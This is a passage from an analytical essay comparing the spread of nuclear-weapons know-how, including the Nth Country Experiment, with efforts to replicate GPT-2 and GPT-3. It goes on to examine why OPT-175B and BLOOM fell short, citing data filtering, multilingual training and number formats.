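The wartime Americans did not know which approach would work, so they produced two bomb materials, uranium and plutonium, and worked on two ways of setting off the explosion. Later programmes knew that both materials and both methods had worked, and could choose one of each. MacKenzie and Spinardi think this considerably helped the early Soviet project, which could concentrate on plutonium without having to separate uranium equally fast. The potential saving was enormous, given that building the American plutonium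 reactors employed 45,000 people at its peak.

In its official history, published in 1945, the United States government disclosed that it had produced both enriched uranium and plutonium. This goes a little beyond the demonstration effect, because an explosion alone doesn't reveal what is inside the bomb. It is explicit knowledge, though it takes only a sentence to pass on. If Khariton was right that Fuchs's papers did little to reduce the experimental work, knowing which broad approaches had worked may have saved the Soviet Union more work than some of the detailed information did. An AI developer gives away a similar hint when it mentions that a new model is a larger version of a familiar design.

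### Evidence against a strong reading of tacit knowledge

The overseas programmes' first tests succeeded, which counts against the view that nobody can build a bomb without learning from people who already have. An informed source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that rumours of an earlier failure in India were false, although the Indians had run into a serious problem.

One reason for these successes may be that a team can practise most of the work without using up nuclear material. In eighteen months of research, workshops supplied Los Alamos with more than 20,000 pieces of shaped explosive for test firings, and rejected many more. Their cost hardly mattered next to that of the plutonium, which was something like a billion dollars. A team therefore had years to develop its own skills before a full test. Tacit knowledge may still be important, but a determined follower can replace what it can't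 get from others.

Some of that skill also comes from outside weapons work. Designing a civilian reactor involves many of the same calculations as designing a bomb, and teaches people to handle the same materials. Khariton had worked on ordinary explosives during the war. Dennis adds that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised skill. This is an exception to Carrigan's finding that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work.

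The step from the atomic bomb to the much more powerful hydrogen bomb is harder for the sceptic to explain. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, this step took the United States seven years, from 1945 to 1952. China took three years, the Soviet Union four and Britain five. Only France was slower than the United States, at eight years. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less at this step, because the designers they interviewed were more confident that written knowledge was enough for the part that a hydrogen bomb adds to an atomic bomb.

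The demonstration effect could also explain the faster times. Serious doubts about whether the early designs would work helped delay the American hydrogen bomb, and Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller did not propose the design that became the basis for later ones until 1951. Every other country knew from the start that the goal was reachable. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a group of weapons designers who wrote, in another context, that "the mere fact of knowing" that something is possible can focus attention and effort. By this stage each country also had an experienced team and a supply of nuclear material, which is close to what Bostrom meant by a suitably prepared developer. France had all these advantages and still took eight years, so they evidently did not guarantee a quick result.

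Livermore could use existing American stocks of fissile material, so it is the only one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's cases that shows how long it took to design a bomb without also counting the time to produce the material. Livermore took two and a half years to achieve a successful test, though a team willing to copy an existing design might have been faster.

The programmes may also have done more work than they needed to, because every well-documented one treated its first bomb as a step towards a larger and more advanced arsenal. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a small group with the nuclear material could make a crude bomb using readily available equipment. Teller dismissed the idea as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, arguing that the group would need people with direct experience in several fields. As far as anyone knows,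 no such group has tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi said they could not rule out that one could succeed.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The Livermore laboratory had already tested whether "a few capable physicists", with no experience of nuclear weapons and no access to secret documents, could produce a credible bomb design. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the project, which ran from May 1964 to April 1967. The "Nth country" was whichever country would be next to get the bomb.

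The first two recruits were David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who started half-time. Robert Selden, an army officer, joined full-time in March 1965. Pipkorn had moved to other work by the final year. All three had received physics doctorates in 1964, but in subjects far from weapons work. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden, as far as he could remember, had never heard of the method the team eventually chose, in which ordinary explosives compress a plutonium core. He recalled trying to show what nuclear physics he knew at his job interview, and being puzzled that the interviewer didn't seem to mind how little it was.

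They could use anything in the open literature and ask for help with computing. If they wanted an experiment, they described it in writing to a committee of laboratory staff, who replied with the result it would have given. The committee dealt with them only on paper. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that published some of the project's records, this was because the managers worried that a raised eyebrow could give something away.

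Even so, the designers picked up clues from the people around them. In the autumn of 1965 a secretary rushed round the building collecting notices for a seminar that had gone out before anyone had declassified them, and the designers inferred that the seminar's subject was important to the laboratory. They remarked that such clues would have meant nothing coming from people who knew nothing about weapons. This is a small example of Bostrom's attention hazard, since they learned only that experts cared about the subject.

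The project took about three person-years over two and a half years, rather than the one year Livermore had planned. The designers had a first complete design by December 1965 but felt they needed further calculations. They expected these to take a month or two, but the work took most of another year. They wrote that if they had known how long it would take, they would have submitted the earlier version. They knew that a bomb was possible and still badly misjudged how much work was left, as Oppenheimer had in 1942. So a demonstration seems to give only a rough idea of how hard a task is.

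Dobson and his colleagues listed the advantages of the wartime team at Los Alamos as manpower, experience and motivation, and their own as "knowing that a bomb could be built" and a large literature published since 1945. Dobson later put more weight on knowing that a bomb was possible. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) quotes him as saying that their big advantage over Fermi and Teller was that "we knew it could work". No comparison group had the literature but doubted that a bomb was possible, so nobody can say how much each advantage contributed.

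The designers believed that their final design was credible without a test. They could see no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one, but added that they had felt much the same about the atomic bomb early in the project. Two Livermore physicists reviewed the design using computer codes that the designers had not had. They got different answers for two of the figures and thought that confidence in the predicted size of the explosion was unwarranted. The bomb might still have worked. Dobson recalled Frank telling them afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The main conclusions of the 1967 report are still secret, so his memory cannot be checked against a full official verdict.

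The Nth Country Experiment supports the claim that by the 1960s good physicists could work out much of the theory of a bomb from public sources. Nautilus goes too far in concluding that it showed the limiting factor to be access to nuclear material, not scientific know-how. Under the rules, the designers assumed that anyone could make any material into any shape, which removed most of the work that had given the Soviet and British teams so much trouble. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) points out that designing a bomb on paper is far easier than producing the material, casting the explosives, shaping the parts and assembling them without getting killed.

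When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also noted that they were handicapped because, unlike physicists in a real programme, they could not explain and defend their ideas to a larger group of colleagues. He doubted that stolen blueprints would convey much more than some basic facts, because understanding is far harder to pass on.

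### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bomb material is the closest nuclear counterpart to compute. It cost far more than the design, and other governments could try to stop a follower from getting it. The Nth Country report estimated that the plants for making plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred, whereas three people had done the design. The chips for a large training run can also cost far more than the work of a small group of designers.

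Most countries that wanted the bomb had to build a nuclear industry and learn to run it, while an AI developer can buy or rent chips made by other companies. Much of the delay in bomb programmes therefore has no counterpart in AI, as long as someone is willing to supply the chips. If nobody is, the two cases are much more alike, because making advanced chips takes an industry with plenty of tacit knowledge too. Chips can also be reused after a training run, whereas a nuclear test uses up its fissile material.

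Full-scale nuclear tests, like the largest training runs, are too expensive to repeat freely, but a failed test gives less information and cannot be resumed partway through. The explosion destroys nearby instruments almost immediately, so the designers get little detail about what happened inside the bomb. An AI developer can watch the error throughout the run, save copies of the weights and go back to an earlier copy if training becomes unstable. Its engineers may still not understand what caused the problem, but they can change something and try again from that point.

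Small experiments are useful in both fields, and in AI they are cheap. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with a hundredth of the parameters, trained on a hundredth of the text, needs a ten-thousandth of the compute. At that scale, the DeepSeek-V3 run would take about 280 chip-hours instead of 2.788 million and cost roughly $560 at two dollars an hour, if the chips worked equally efficiently. Developers train series of small models and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens. A follower can do the same to find many of its mistakes before paying for the big run.

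Some problems appear only at full size, though. In modern nuclear weapons, one important process starts only once the explosion is under way, so it is hard to study in the laboratory. Likewise, a team that has trained models on eight chips has had no practice at keeping two thousand working together for two months. The sceptic's case about know-how is strongest here, because people mostly learn this skill by doing it, and only a few organisations can afford training runs that large.

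AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied. A factory could not count on making the same weapon twice from documents, but a computer program can be copied exactly. An engineer who has the code that spreads a training run across thousands of chips doesn't need to rediscover how to write it, though getting it to work on different machines may take skill. Anyone with a model's weights can also make as many identical copies as they like, so there is no factory stage like the one that delayed Khariton's team. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore applies best to followers who have neither the code nor the weights and must train a model themselves.

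AI developers who follow a rival may get more from a demonstration than the later bomb programmes did. A foreign government could observe a nuclear test only from a distance, but anyone with access to a rival's AI model can ask it thousands of questions and find out where it does well and where it fails. This gives the follower a much more detailed standard for judging its own attempts, even if the rival publishes nothing about how the model works.

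The delay caused by a lack of tacit knowledge may matter more in AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Dennis calls this lack a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction. The Soviet Union got its bomb four years after the United States, but the delay hardly mattered because a 1945-type bomb was still a terrible weapon in 1949. An AI model that only matches the best of four years earlier may attract few buyers, because the leading developers will have released better ones. The company that built it could then lose most of what it hoped to gain by following.

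## How long it took others to match GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but said it would not release it. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that OpenAI held the model back because it was so good at generating fake news, and researchers disagreed about whether this was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt. OpenAI did publish a paper describing the model, and over the next six months it released smaller versions, the largest about half the size of the full model. Until OpenAI released the full model, anyone else who wanted it had to rebuild it.

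### Two attempts to rebuild GPT-2

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate in Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, written as ConnorJL, he said the project took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May 2019. He had never used this type of model. Google lent him chips for free through a scheme for researchers, and by his account the machine was more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. The training run took about a week, and he spent 600 to 800 euros of his own money on preparing the data, testing the code and running experiments.

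Leahy thought at first he had matched GPT-2, but his testing was flawed, partly because he had let test text mix with the training data. OpenAI helped him measure the model again, and he published the new scores in a follow-up post, *Addendum*. The scores are perplexities, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 18.7 and Leahy's model 43.8. On newspaper text the scores were 36.5 and 202.3, and on predicting the last word of a passage they were 8.6 and 109.5. Leahy doubted that his model could generate text even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

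A shortage of compute can't explain this, since Leahy had at least as much as OpenAI. He also had the paper, but it left out details such as how OpenAI had changed the size of its adjustments to the parameters during the run. He also had to use a different method of adjustment because the original didn't fit in his chips' memory. He was in much the same position as Collins's laser builders, who worked from a circuit diagram and got no beam. He believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but he decided not to fix them or release the model, so nobody knows how much longer he would have needed.

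Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, came much closer, though they had no experience of language modelling either. The encyclopedia entry *GPT 2* dates their model to August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again supplied. They couldn't find out exactly how OpenAI had filtered its training text, and their attempts to ask OpenAI's researchers failed. Even so, they reported "similar perplexities over most datasets" and put the weights online.

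The two projects used the same source of free chips and much the same public information. It probably helped that Gokaslan and Cohen started from the code for Grover, a similar model that another group had already trained on a similarly large body of text. They barely changed its settings, so they could avoid many choices that Leahy had to guess at. Two projects are too few to be sure of this, and the students themselves made the claim of similar performance.

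Even the smallest GPT-2 is hard to copy exactly. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, the blogger suzyahyah (2025) matched it on one common test but not on two others. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) built a version that predicted unseen text better than OpenAI's but did worse on a test of following instructions. He suspected that OpenAI had trained on more text than theory recommends, but when he tried that himself, it hardly helped. A follower can evidently match a model on one measure and fall short on another without knowing why, and people have argued over the copies of GPT-3 for much the same reason.

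### From GPT-3 to PaLM

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took roughly a hundred times as much compute to train as GPT-2, so two students with a borrowed machine could not have reproduced it. OpenAI published the paper in May 2020 and later let people use the model through an online service, but did not release the weights or the training software.

The fullest account of what followed is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier wrote for the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2022. Most of its figures are estimates from public information. Cottier put the compute cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million, and the total at perhaps $49 million including preliminary experiments and failed attempts. GPT-3's core team had 25 people.

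The table lists the most relevant models. The compute figures for PaLM, OPT-175B and BLOOM come from the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, and the others are Cottier's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | Performance against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Published May 2020 | 3.1 | – |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Trained by December 2020, published December 2021 | At least 1 | Better |
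| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Trained by January 2022, announced February 2022 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Clearly worse |
| PaLM | Google | Published April 2022 | 25 | Much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Trained by about January 2022, published May 2022 | 3.2 | Disputed |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Available by July 2022 | 3.9 | Disputed |

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was the first to match GPT-3. It trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, so it had a better model seven months after OpenAI's paper. DeepMind reported that Gopher beat the best earlier results, including GPT-3's, on 81 per cent of the tasks it was tested on.

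The figure of seven months depends on which dates are compared. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 by October 2019, in which case the gap between the two finished models was about fourteen months. DeepMind then kept Gopher private for a year, so the gap between the published papers was about nineteen months. DeepMind also had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that work on larger language models began soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

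Several companies announced models of about GPT-3's size or larger in 2021. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised a reported $34.5 million, had one by about June. Naver produced a Korean model, Inspur and Baidu produced Chinese ones, and Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia trained one with 530 billion parameters. But parameter count is a poor guide to performance. PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and several partners, had 207 billion parameters, but its developers used only about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, and Cottier was 90 per cent confident that it was clearly worse than GPT-3.

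Google could probably have built a GPT-3 equivalent before OpenAI did. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google had the resources even before OpenAI, though she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. Cottier estimated that Google took 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, whose paper came out in April 2022. Google never built a copy of GPT-3, and PaLM surpassed it by a wide margin, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times the compute.

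EleutherAI, an independent research collective that Leahy had co-founded, did set out to copy GPT-3, with no budget. Google's scheme for researchers couldn't supply enough compute this time, so EleutherAI turned to CoreWeave, a cloud company that lent it chips in return for help testing its new hardware. Two people did most of the work on the resulting 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which performed significantly worse than GPT-3. One of them, Sid Black, told Cottier that the group would probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips. Black put the chance at 40 to 50 per cent after reading a draft in which Cottier doubted this. Some people argue that EleutherAI stopped partly by choice. If so, its smaller model is weaker evidence about what an unfunded group could have managed.

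By September 2022 Cottier had found twelve models, besides GPT-3, that were similar to it in design and had taken at least 10²³ FLOP to train. He was 85 per cent confident that all the publicly known ones came from companies with a focus on machine learning and more than $10 million in capital, or from such companies working with universities or governments. His survey leaves out any models that developers kept secret. Anthropic, whose founders included people who had built GPT-3, may have matched it privately by mid-2021, but that date is an outsider's guess.

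### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Researchers at Meta built OPT-175B so that people outside a few rich companies could study a model of GPT-3's size. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained in *OPT* that outsiders could use such models only through paid services, if at all, and that without the weights they couldn't properly investigate bias, toxicity or why the models work. They said they aimed to replicate GPT-3, and they largely followed its published settings. They trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips, a newer generation than OpenAI had used. In May 2022 they published their code and a logbook of the training run, and offered the weights to researchers who applied.

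Cottier estimated that the compute for OPT's final run cost $1.7 million, a seventh as much as GPT-3's, mainly because OPT used better chips. He counted 11 people on the core team and estimated that the project took 78 days from start to finished model, only two weeks less than GPT-3's 92 days. At the highest speed that Zhang and colleagues reported, the chips could have done the work in about 25 days, but the run stretched over two months, partly because failing hardware forced at least 35 manual restarts.

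So building the model took less than three of the 23 months between OpenAI's paper and Meta's. About four months passed between the end of training and publication, and the other sixteen or so passed before the project began. Meta's researchers spent some of that time training smaller models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they had practice before they started on OPT-175B. Even so, the 23-month lag doesn't measure how long it takes a company like Meta to copy GPT-3 once it decides to.

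BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration of academic, industrial and independent researchers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started it with French state computing bodies. French research agencies gave the project about €3 million worth of computing on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, where it used A100 chips. BigScience wanted to give the public a very large multilingual model and, unlike Meta, let anyone download the weights. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, almost the same as GPT-3, and BigScience trained it on 366 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Cottier described BLOOM as similar to GPT-3 but not a replica, because its aims were different.

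### Whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues concluded that OPT-175B was comparable to GPT-3. They compared its results on 16 standard tests of language understanding, reasoning and common sense with the scores in OpenAI's 2020 paper. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tests and did worse on three. Both families of models behaved erratically on the other three, probably because those tests were small (one had only 56 questions). With examples in the prompt, the two performed similarly on average according to the main text of the researchers' paper, but OPT lagged behind according to a chart caption.

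Some of the differences may come from the testing. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's service on one reading test where OPT did badly, and couldn't reproduce OpenAI's published score. They suspected the two teams had set up the test differently. They left that test out of their averages, along with another that seemed to favour OPT.

On the remaining 14 tests, OPT's accuracy was about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3's on average. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same design and its performance differed from the original's by no more than 2 per cent, so OPT only just qualified. He admitted that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. He chose it partly because Meta's researchers had called their model comparable to GPT-3, so his verdict isn't really independent of theirs.

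The best-known dissent is a blog post by the researcher Jingfeng Yang, *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023). Yang counted a reproduction as a failure if a model of similar or larger size did not match the performance in the original GPT-3 paper. By that standard he called PaLM a success and both OPT-175B and BLOOM failures "to some extent". He accepted that OPT's developers had claimed to match GPT-3 on some tasks, but doubted that OPT would match it across the wider range of tasks OpenAI had used. He mainly blamed the training text and how the teams handled unstable training.

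Yang's other evidence compares OPT and BLOOM with later versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions after 2020. By early 2023 most people used those versions. Yang cited users' experience and HELM, a broad evaluation of language models from Stanford University, as evidence that OpenAI's current models were much better than OPT and BLOOM. They probably were, but a perfect copy of the 2020 model would also have done worse than them. Yang anticipated this objection and pointed out that the instruction-trained versions of OPT and BLOOM were also much worse than OpenAI's. That comparison is fairer, although the difference could come from the instruction training rather than the original models.

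The 2020 paper had no results for several tests of bias and toxicity, so for these Zhang and colleagues compared OPT with Davinci, the later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was offering through its service. OPT was considerably better at recognising hate speech, slightly more inclined towards stereotypes and more likely to produce toxic text. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added safety controls to Davinci, so these results are weak evidence of how close OPT came to the original GPT-3. They also found that OPT responded poorly to direct instructions, which users of OpenAI's newer models would have noticed at once. It often wrote a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out.

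In January 2023, a few weeks before Yang's post, Cottier added a note to his work accepting that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable overall than GPT-3. He left the rest unchanged for lack of time. OPT probably came close to GPT-3 on the tests in Meta's paper but fell short in wider use. Calling BLOOM a "failure" is a little harsh, since its developers were not trying to replicate GPT-3, and Yang himself credited it with better results on some multilingual tasks.

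If OPT doesn't count, 23 months is only a lower limit on how long it took to replicate GPT-3 openly. In November 2022, two and a half years after OpenAI's paper, Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download. This doesn't affect the date of the first match, because nobody seriously disputes that Gopher and PaLM were better than GPT-3. Their developers had not tried to copy it, and they did not release the weights.

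### What slowed the followers and what helped them

Cottier concluded that access to compute was the biggest obstacle for followers, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. Data and ideas mattered much less. He estimated that collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would cost about $660,000, and most of the relevant insights became public. For an average project, he estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as labour in total, with an interval of 3 to 81. But his labour figure includes only salaries, not the cost of finding and hiring people who can do this work.

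This fits the sceptical view that followers need much more than a demonstration, though it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to compute and how much to know-how. The companies that could pay for the chips also employed many of the experienced engineers, so looking at who succeeded doesn't separate the two. Leahy's attempt at GPT-2 comes closer to isolating know-how, because he had all the compute he needed and still did badly. The best evidence for compute is Black's view that EleutherAI might have succeeded with more chips, though he thought the chance was no better than even.

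DeepMind and Google are the hardest cases to explain for anyone who doubts the demonstration effect. They already had the engineers, data and computing power they needed, but Cottier thinks they lacked insight into how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictably language models improve with scale. A demonstration can supply much of that insight. DeepMind had been paying closer attention to scaling than Google, and it caught up sooner. Both fit Bostrom's description of a suitably prepared developer, and the demonstration seems to have helped them much more than it helped EleutherAI, which was already convinced of the value of scaling but lacked the chips.

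Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most sped up followers, ahead of donated compute and free software for training large models. The main surge of interest came after people with access to OpenAI's service began posting on Twitter what they had made the model do, although the paper with its results was already public. This looks like an example of Bostrom's attention hazard. However, Cottier was very uncertain whether the excitement changed any particular laboratory's plans, so the ranking is a judgement about the whole field.

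Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its paper on scaling laws, another developer would have taken six months (with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months) to discover either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's capabilities. This is shorter than the seven months DeepMind took to match GPT-3 with both papers in hand because the estimate is for whichever discovery came first, and a developer can find a scaling law with much smaller models.

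Cottier also estimated how far GPT-3 brought its rivals' work forward, which is a more useful figure. His best guess was again six months for both DeepMind and Google, with the same wide interval. As a rough check, he estimated when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, using past trends in training compute and the opinion of one researcher who had trained large language models. He concluded that it arrived about 11 months early, with an interval of 5 to 17 months. That makes it less likely that someone else was about to publish an equivalent model, but it doesn't show what DeepMind or Google would have done without GPT-3.

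Even Cottier's estimated six-month speedup can't be attributed entirely to the demonstration effect. OpenAI's papers described the model's design as well as its results, and Cottier couldn't separate their influence from the effects of publicity or of inside knowledge that reached rivals earlier. Taken at face value, his estimate implies that without GPT-3, DeepMind would have finished Gopher in about June 2021 instead of December 2020, though the interval runs from January 2021 to June 2022.

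## Why OPT-175B and BLOOM were judged weaker than GPT-3

OPT-175B and BLOOM had about as many parameters as GPT-3 and took slightly more compute to train, so a lack of chips can't explain why many people found them weaker. They are some of the sceptic's best evidence from AI if their developers lacked the tacit knowledge of OpenAI's engineers, but much weaker evidence if the developers only lacked a private OpenAI dataset or wanted a different sort of model.

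Yang compiled a long list of possible causes by comparing published papers. He ran no experiments, and he qualified most of the entries with "might" or "probably". BigScience did run experiments before it trained BLOOM. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes ablations, in which researchers train small models that differ in one respect and compare their scores. Most of BigScience's small models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 112 billion tokens. The score was average accuracy on 27 English tasks, on which random guessing would get 33.3 per cent. The small models scored only in the low forties, so a loss of one or two points is a fair part of a model's gain over guessing. BLOOM was about 135 times larger, and results from small models don't always hold for large ones.

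### Filtering and duplicates

Yang thinks that OPT and BLOOM suffered because their developers did not filter their web data with a quality classifier, a small program that learns from examples to tell trusted writing from random web pages. Much of the web is spam, menus and garbled text, and a model that trains on it uses compute to learn to predict spam. About 60 per cent of the text GPT-3 trained on came from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and OpenAI used a classifier to keep the pages that most resembled trusted writing. Google did the same for PaLM.

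Zhang and colleagues built OPT's corpus from collections others had prepared and describe no classifier of their own. BigScience had reservations about automatic filters, and its paper, *BLOOM* (2022), cites a pornography block list that also removed text in African American English. BigScience instead had fluent speakers of each language set the thresholds for discarding text that didn't look "written by humans for humans". This removed spam but didn't rank the remaining text by quality.

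Le Scao and colleagues trained the same model on three public collections, though they didn't test a classifier directly. It scored 42.79 on the Pile, which combines web pages with sources such as academic papers and computer code, 42.77 on C4, and 41.72 on OSCAR. C4 and OSCAR are both filtered versions of Common Crawl, so differences in filtering seem to account for about a point. BLOOM's developers took 38 per cent of their corpus from a later version of OSCAR, which Le Scao and colleagues considered better than the one they tested.

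After 300 billion tokens of the Pile, Le Scao and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 43.46. GPT-Neo, which EleutherAI had trained at the same size on the same collection, scored 42.94. A model on OpenAI's paid service, which they inferred from its scores to be about the same size, scored 45.30. The two models trained on the same text were half a point apart, and OpenAI's was nearly two points ahead of the better one. Le Scao and colleagues thought the data was the most likely reason, but they couldn't check, because nobody outside OpenAI could obtain or rebuild GPT-3's training text. This comparison is probably the best evidence that data explains much of the gap, though OpenAI may also have used better training methods that outsiders didn't know about.

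Duplicate documents in the training data are a weaker candidate explanation. Web archives often contain many copies of an article, and a model that sees a passage repeatedly may learn to recite it, using compute that could have gone on new text. Zhang and colleagues removed documents that overlapped with another by at least 95 per cent. They found the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advised other users to remove more. Yang took this to mean that many duplicates remained in OPT's corpus. Zhang and colleagues didn't quite say that, although a 95 per cent threshold would miss an article reprinted elsewhere with a new introduction. Yang also mentioned recent research suggesting that duplicates do less harm than people had thought, and nobody has retrained OPT without them.

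### Sources and languages

A model trained on many kinds of text should handle more kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, partly because they made training small models more likely to become unstable. The parts they kept include Wikipedia, patents, film subtitles and old books, but no computer code and no collection of academic papers. An engineering problem therefore seems to have narrowed the range of text OPT was trained on. Zhang and colleagues also added a large amount of Reddit discussion. Yang thinks this made OPT better at dialogue, and it may also be why OPT tended to answer an instruction by writing a conversation that began with that instruction.

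Yang criticizes BLOOM's corpus, ROOTS, for containing too many academic datasets and too little of the general web. The ablations give this little support, since the Pile has plenty of academic text and did at least as well as C4, which comes entirely from the web.

The number of languages is a better explanation. ROOTS contains 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and only about 30 per cent of it is English. If BLOOM trained on the languages in those proportions, it saw roughly 110 billion tokens of English. GPT-3 saw 300 billion tokens in all, most of them English. (The estimate for BLOOM is rough, because some languages need more bytes per token than others.)

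Le Scao and colleagues tested how much multilingual training might reduce performance. A small model trained only on English scored 41.72, while one trained on the same number of tokens divided among 13 languages scored 38.55. This was the largest loss in any of their ablations, and more than a third of the English model's margin over guessing. Larger models seem to lose less. In another series of models, trained on a wider range of languages, the smallest got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training, whereas the largest, with about 6 billion parameters, kept improving in every language. The loss for a model of BLOOM's size was therefore probably smaller, but nobody measured it.

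BigScience accepted weaker performance in English to make BLOOM multilingual. Any three participants fluent in a language could propose adding it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. Tests in English measure the resulting loss but miss most of the benefit of including other languages.

### Corpus size and tokens seen

Yang also compared the size of each corpus with the number of tokens each model was trained on. The two can differ because a developer can use only part of a corpus or go through it more than once. The table gives his figures and the average number of passes calculated from them.

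| Model | Tokens in corpus (billions) | Tokens seen (billions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 | 300 | 0.6 |
| OPT-175B | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 341 | 366 | 1.1 |
| PaLM | 780 | 770 | 1.0 |

The rows for OPT and BLOOM match the developers' own papers. Zhang and colleagues reported a corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens and planned to train on 300 billion. BLOOM's developers planned to train on their 341 billion tokens once, but added 25 billion tokens of repeated text in response to new research on scaling laws. The two columns are easy to confuse. *Lessons from OPT logbook*, a set of personal notes, gives OPT's corpus size, 180 billion tokens, as the number it trained on.

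Yang suggested that longer training on a larger corpus helped GPT-3 and PaLM. This is plausible for PaLM, but GPT-3 was trained on no more tokens than OPT and fewer than BLOOM. OpenAI did have more text to choose from, so it could leave 200 billion tokens unused and train more often on its best sources. OPT's developers had to go through their whole corpus nearly twice. The second pass probably did little harm in itself, but needing it meant they couldn't be selective about their text.

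### Loss spikes and number formats

A model's prediction error, or loss, normally falls fairly smoothly during training. A sudden jump is called a loss spike. This can happen when an adjustment to the parameters is too large, which makes the model predict worse and leads to another large adjustment. Some models recover, while others settle at a higher loss or keep getting worse, in which case training has diverged. Researchers still don't fully understand the causes. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* suggests two possible causes in a 7-billion-parameter model: the numbers that represent tokens were shrinking, and abnormally large values were appearing in the early layers.

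Some of the trouble comes from how computers store numbers. To save memory and time, developers do much of the training arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Both common formats use one bit for the sign. Float16 uses five bits for the exponent, which sets the range of possible sizes, and ten for the digits, while bfloat16 uses eight and seven. As a result, the largest number float16 can store is 65,504, compared with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for bfloat16.

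Suppose a value inside the model reaches 70,000 during a spike. That is too large for float16, so the computer records it as infinity. If a later step subtracts one infinity from another, the result is "not a number", and so is the result of nearly every calculation that uses it. In bfloat16 the computer stores the value as 70,144, which is slightly wrong but harmless, and training continues. But bfloat16 is less precise than float16. It can't distinguish 256 from 257, so developers keep the most sensitive sums in a 32-bit format.

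Float16 also has trouble with very small numbers. If a parameter's error signal is 0.00000001, float16 rounds it to zero and the parameter stops learning. Developers avoid this with loss scaling. They multiply the loss by a large factor before computing the error signals, then divide the signals by the same factor afterwards. With a factor of 65,536, the signal becomes about 0.00066, which float16 can store. In the dynamic version that OPT's developers used, the software lowers the factor whenever a value overflows and raises it again when overflows stop. If the factor keeps falling, the values inside the model are probably growing uncontrollably.

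Zhang and colleagues stored OPT's weights in float16, although their A100 chips also supported bfloat16. BigScience had earlier used float16 to train a 104-billion-parameter model on older chips, and training diverged beyond recovery. It then trained BLOOM in bfloat16 on A100s and had only one loss spike, from which the model quickly recovered. *BLOOM* credits the new format with solving the problem. This is good evidence but not a controlled experiment, because the chips and the model's size also changed, and the published ablations didn't compare number formats. An unstable run also doesn't necessarily produce a weaker model, so float16 would explain OPT's weakness only if its loss spikes did lasting damage or the developers gave something up to avoid them.

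### BLOOM's extra normalisation layer

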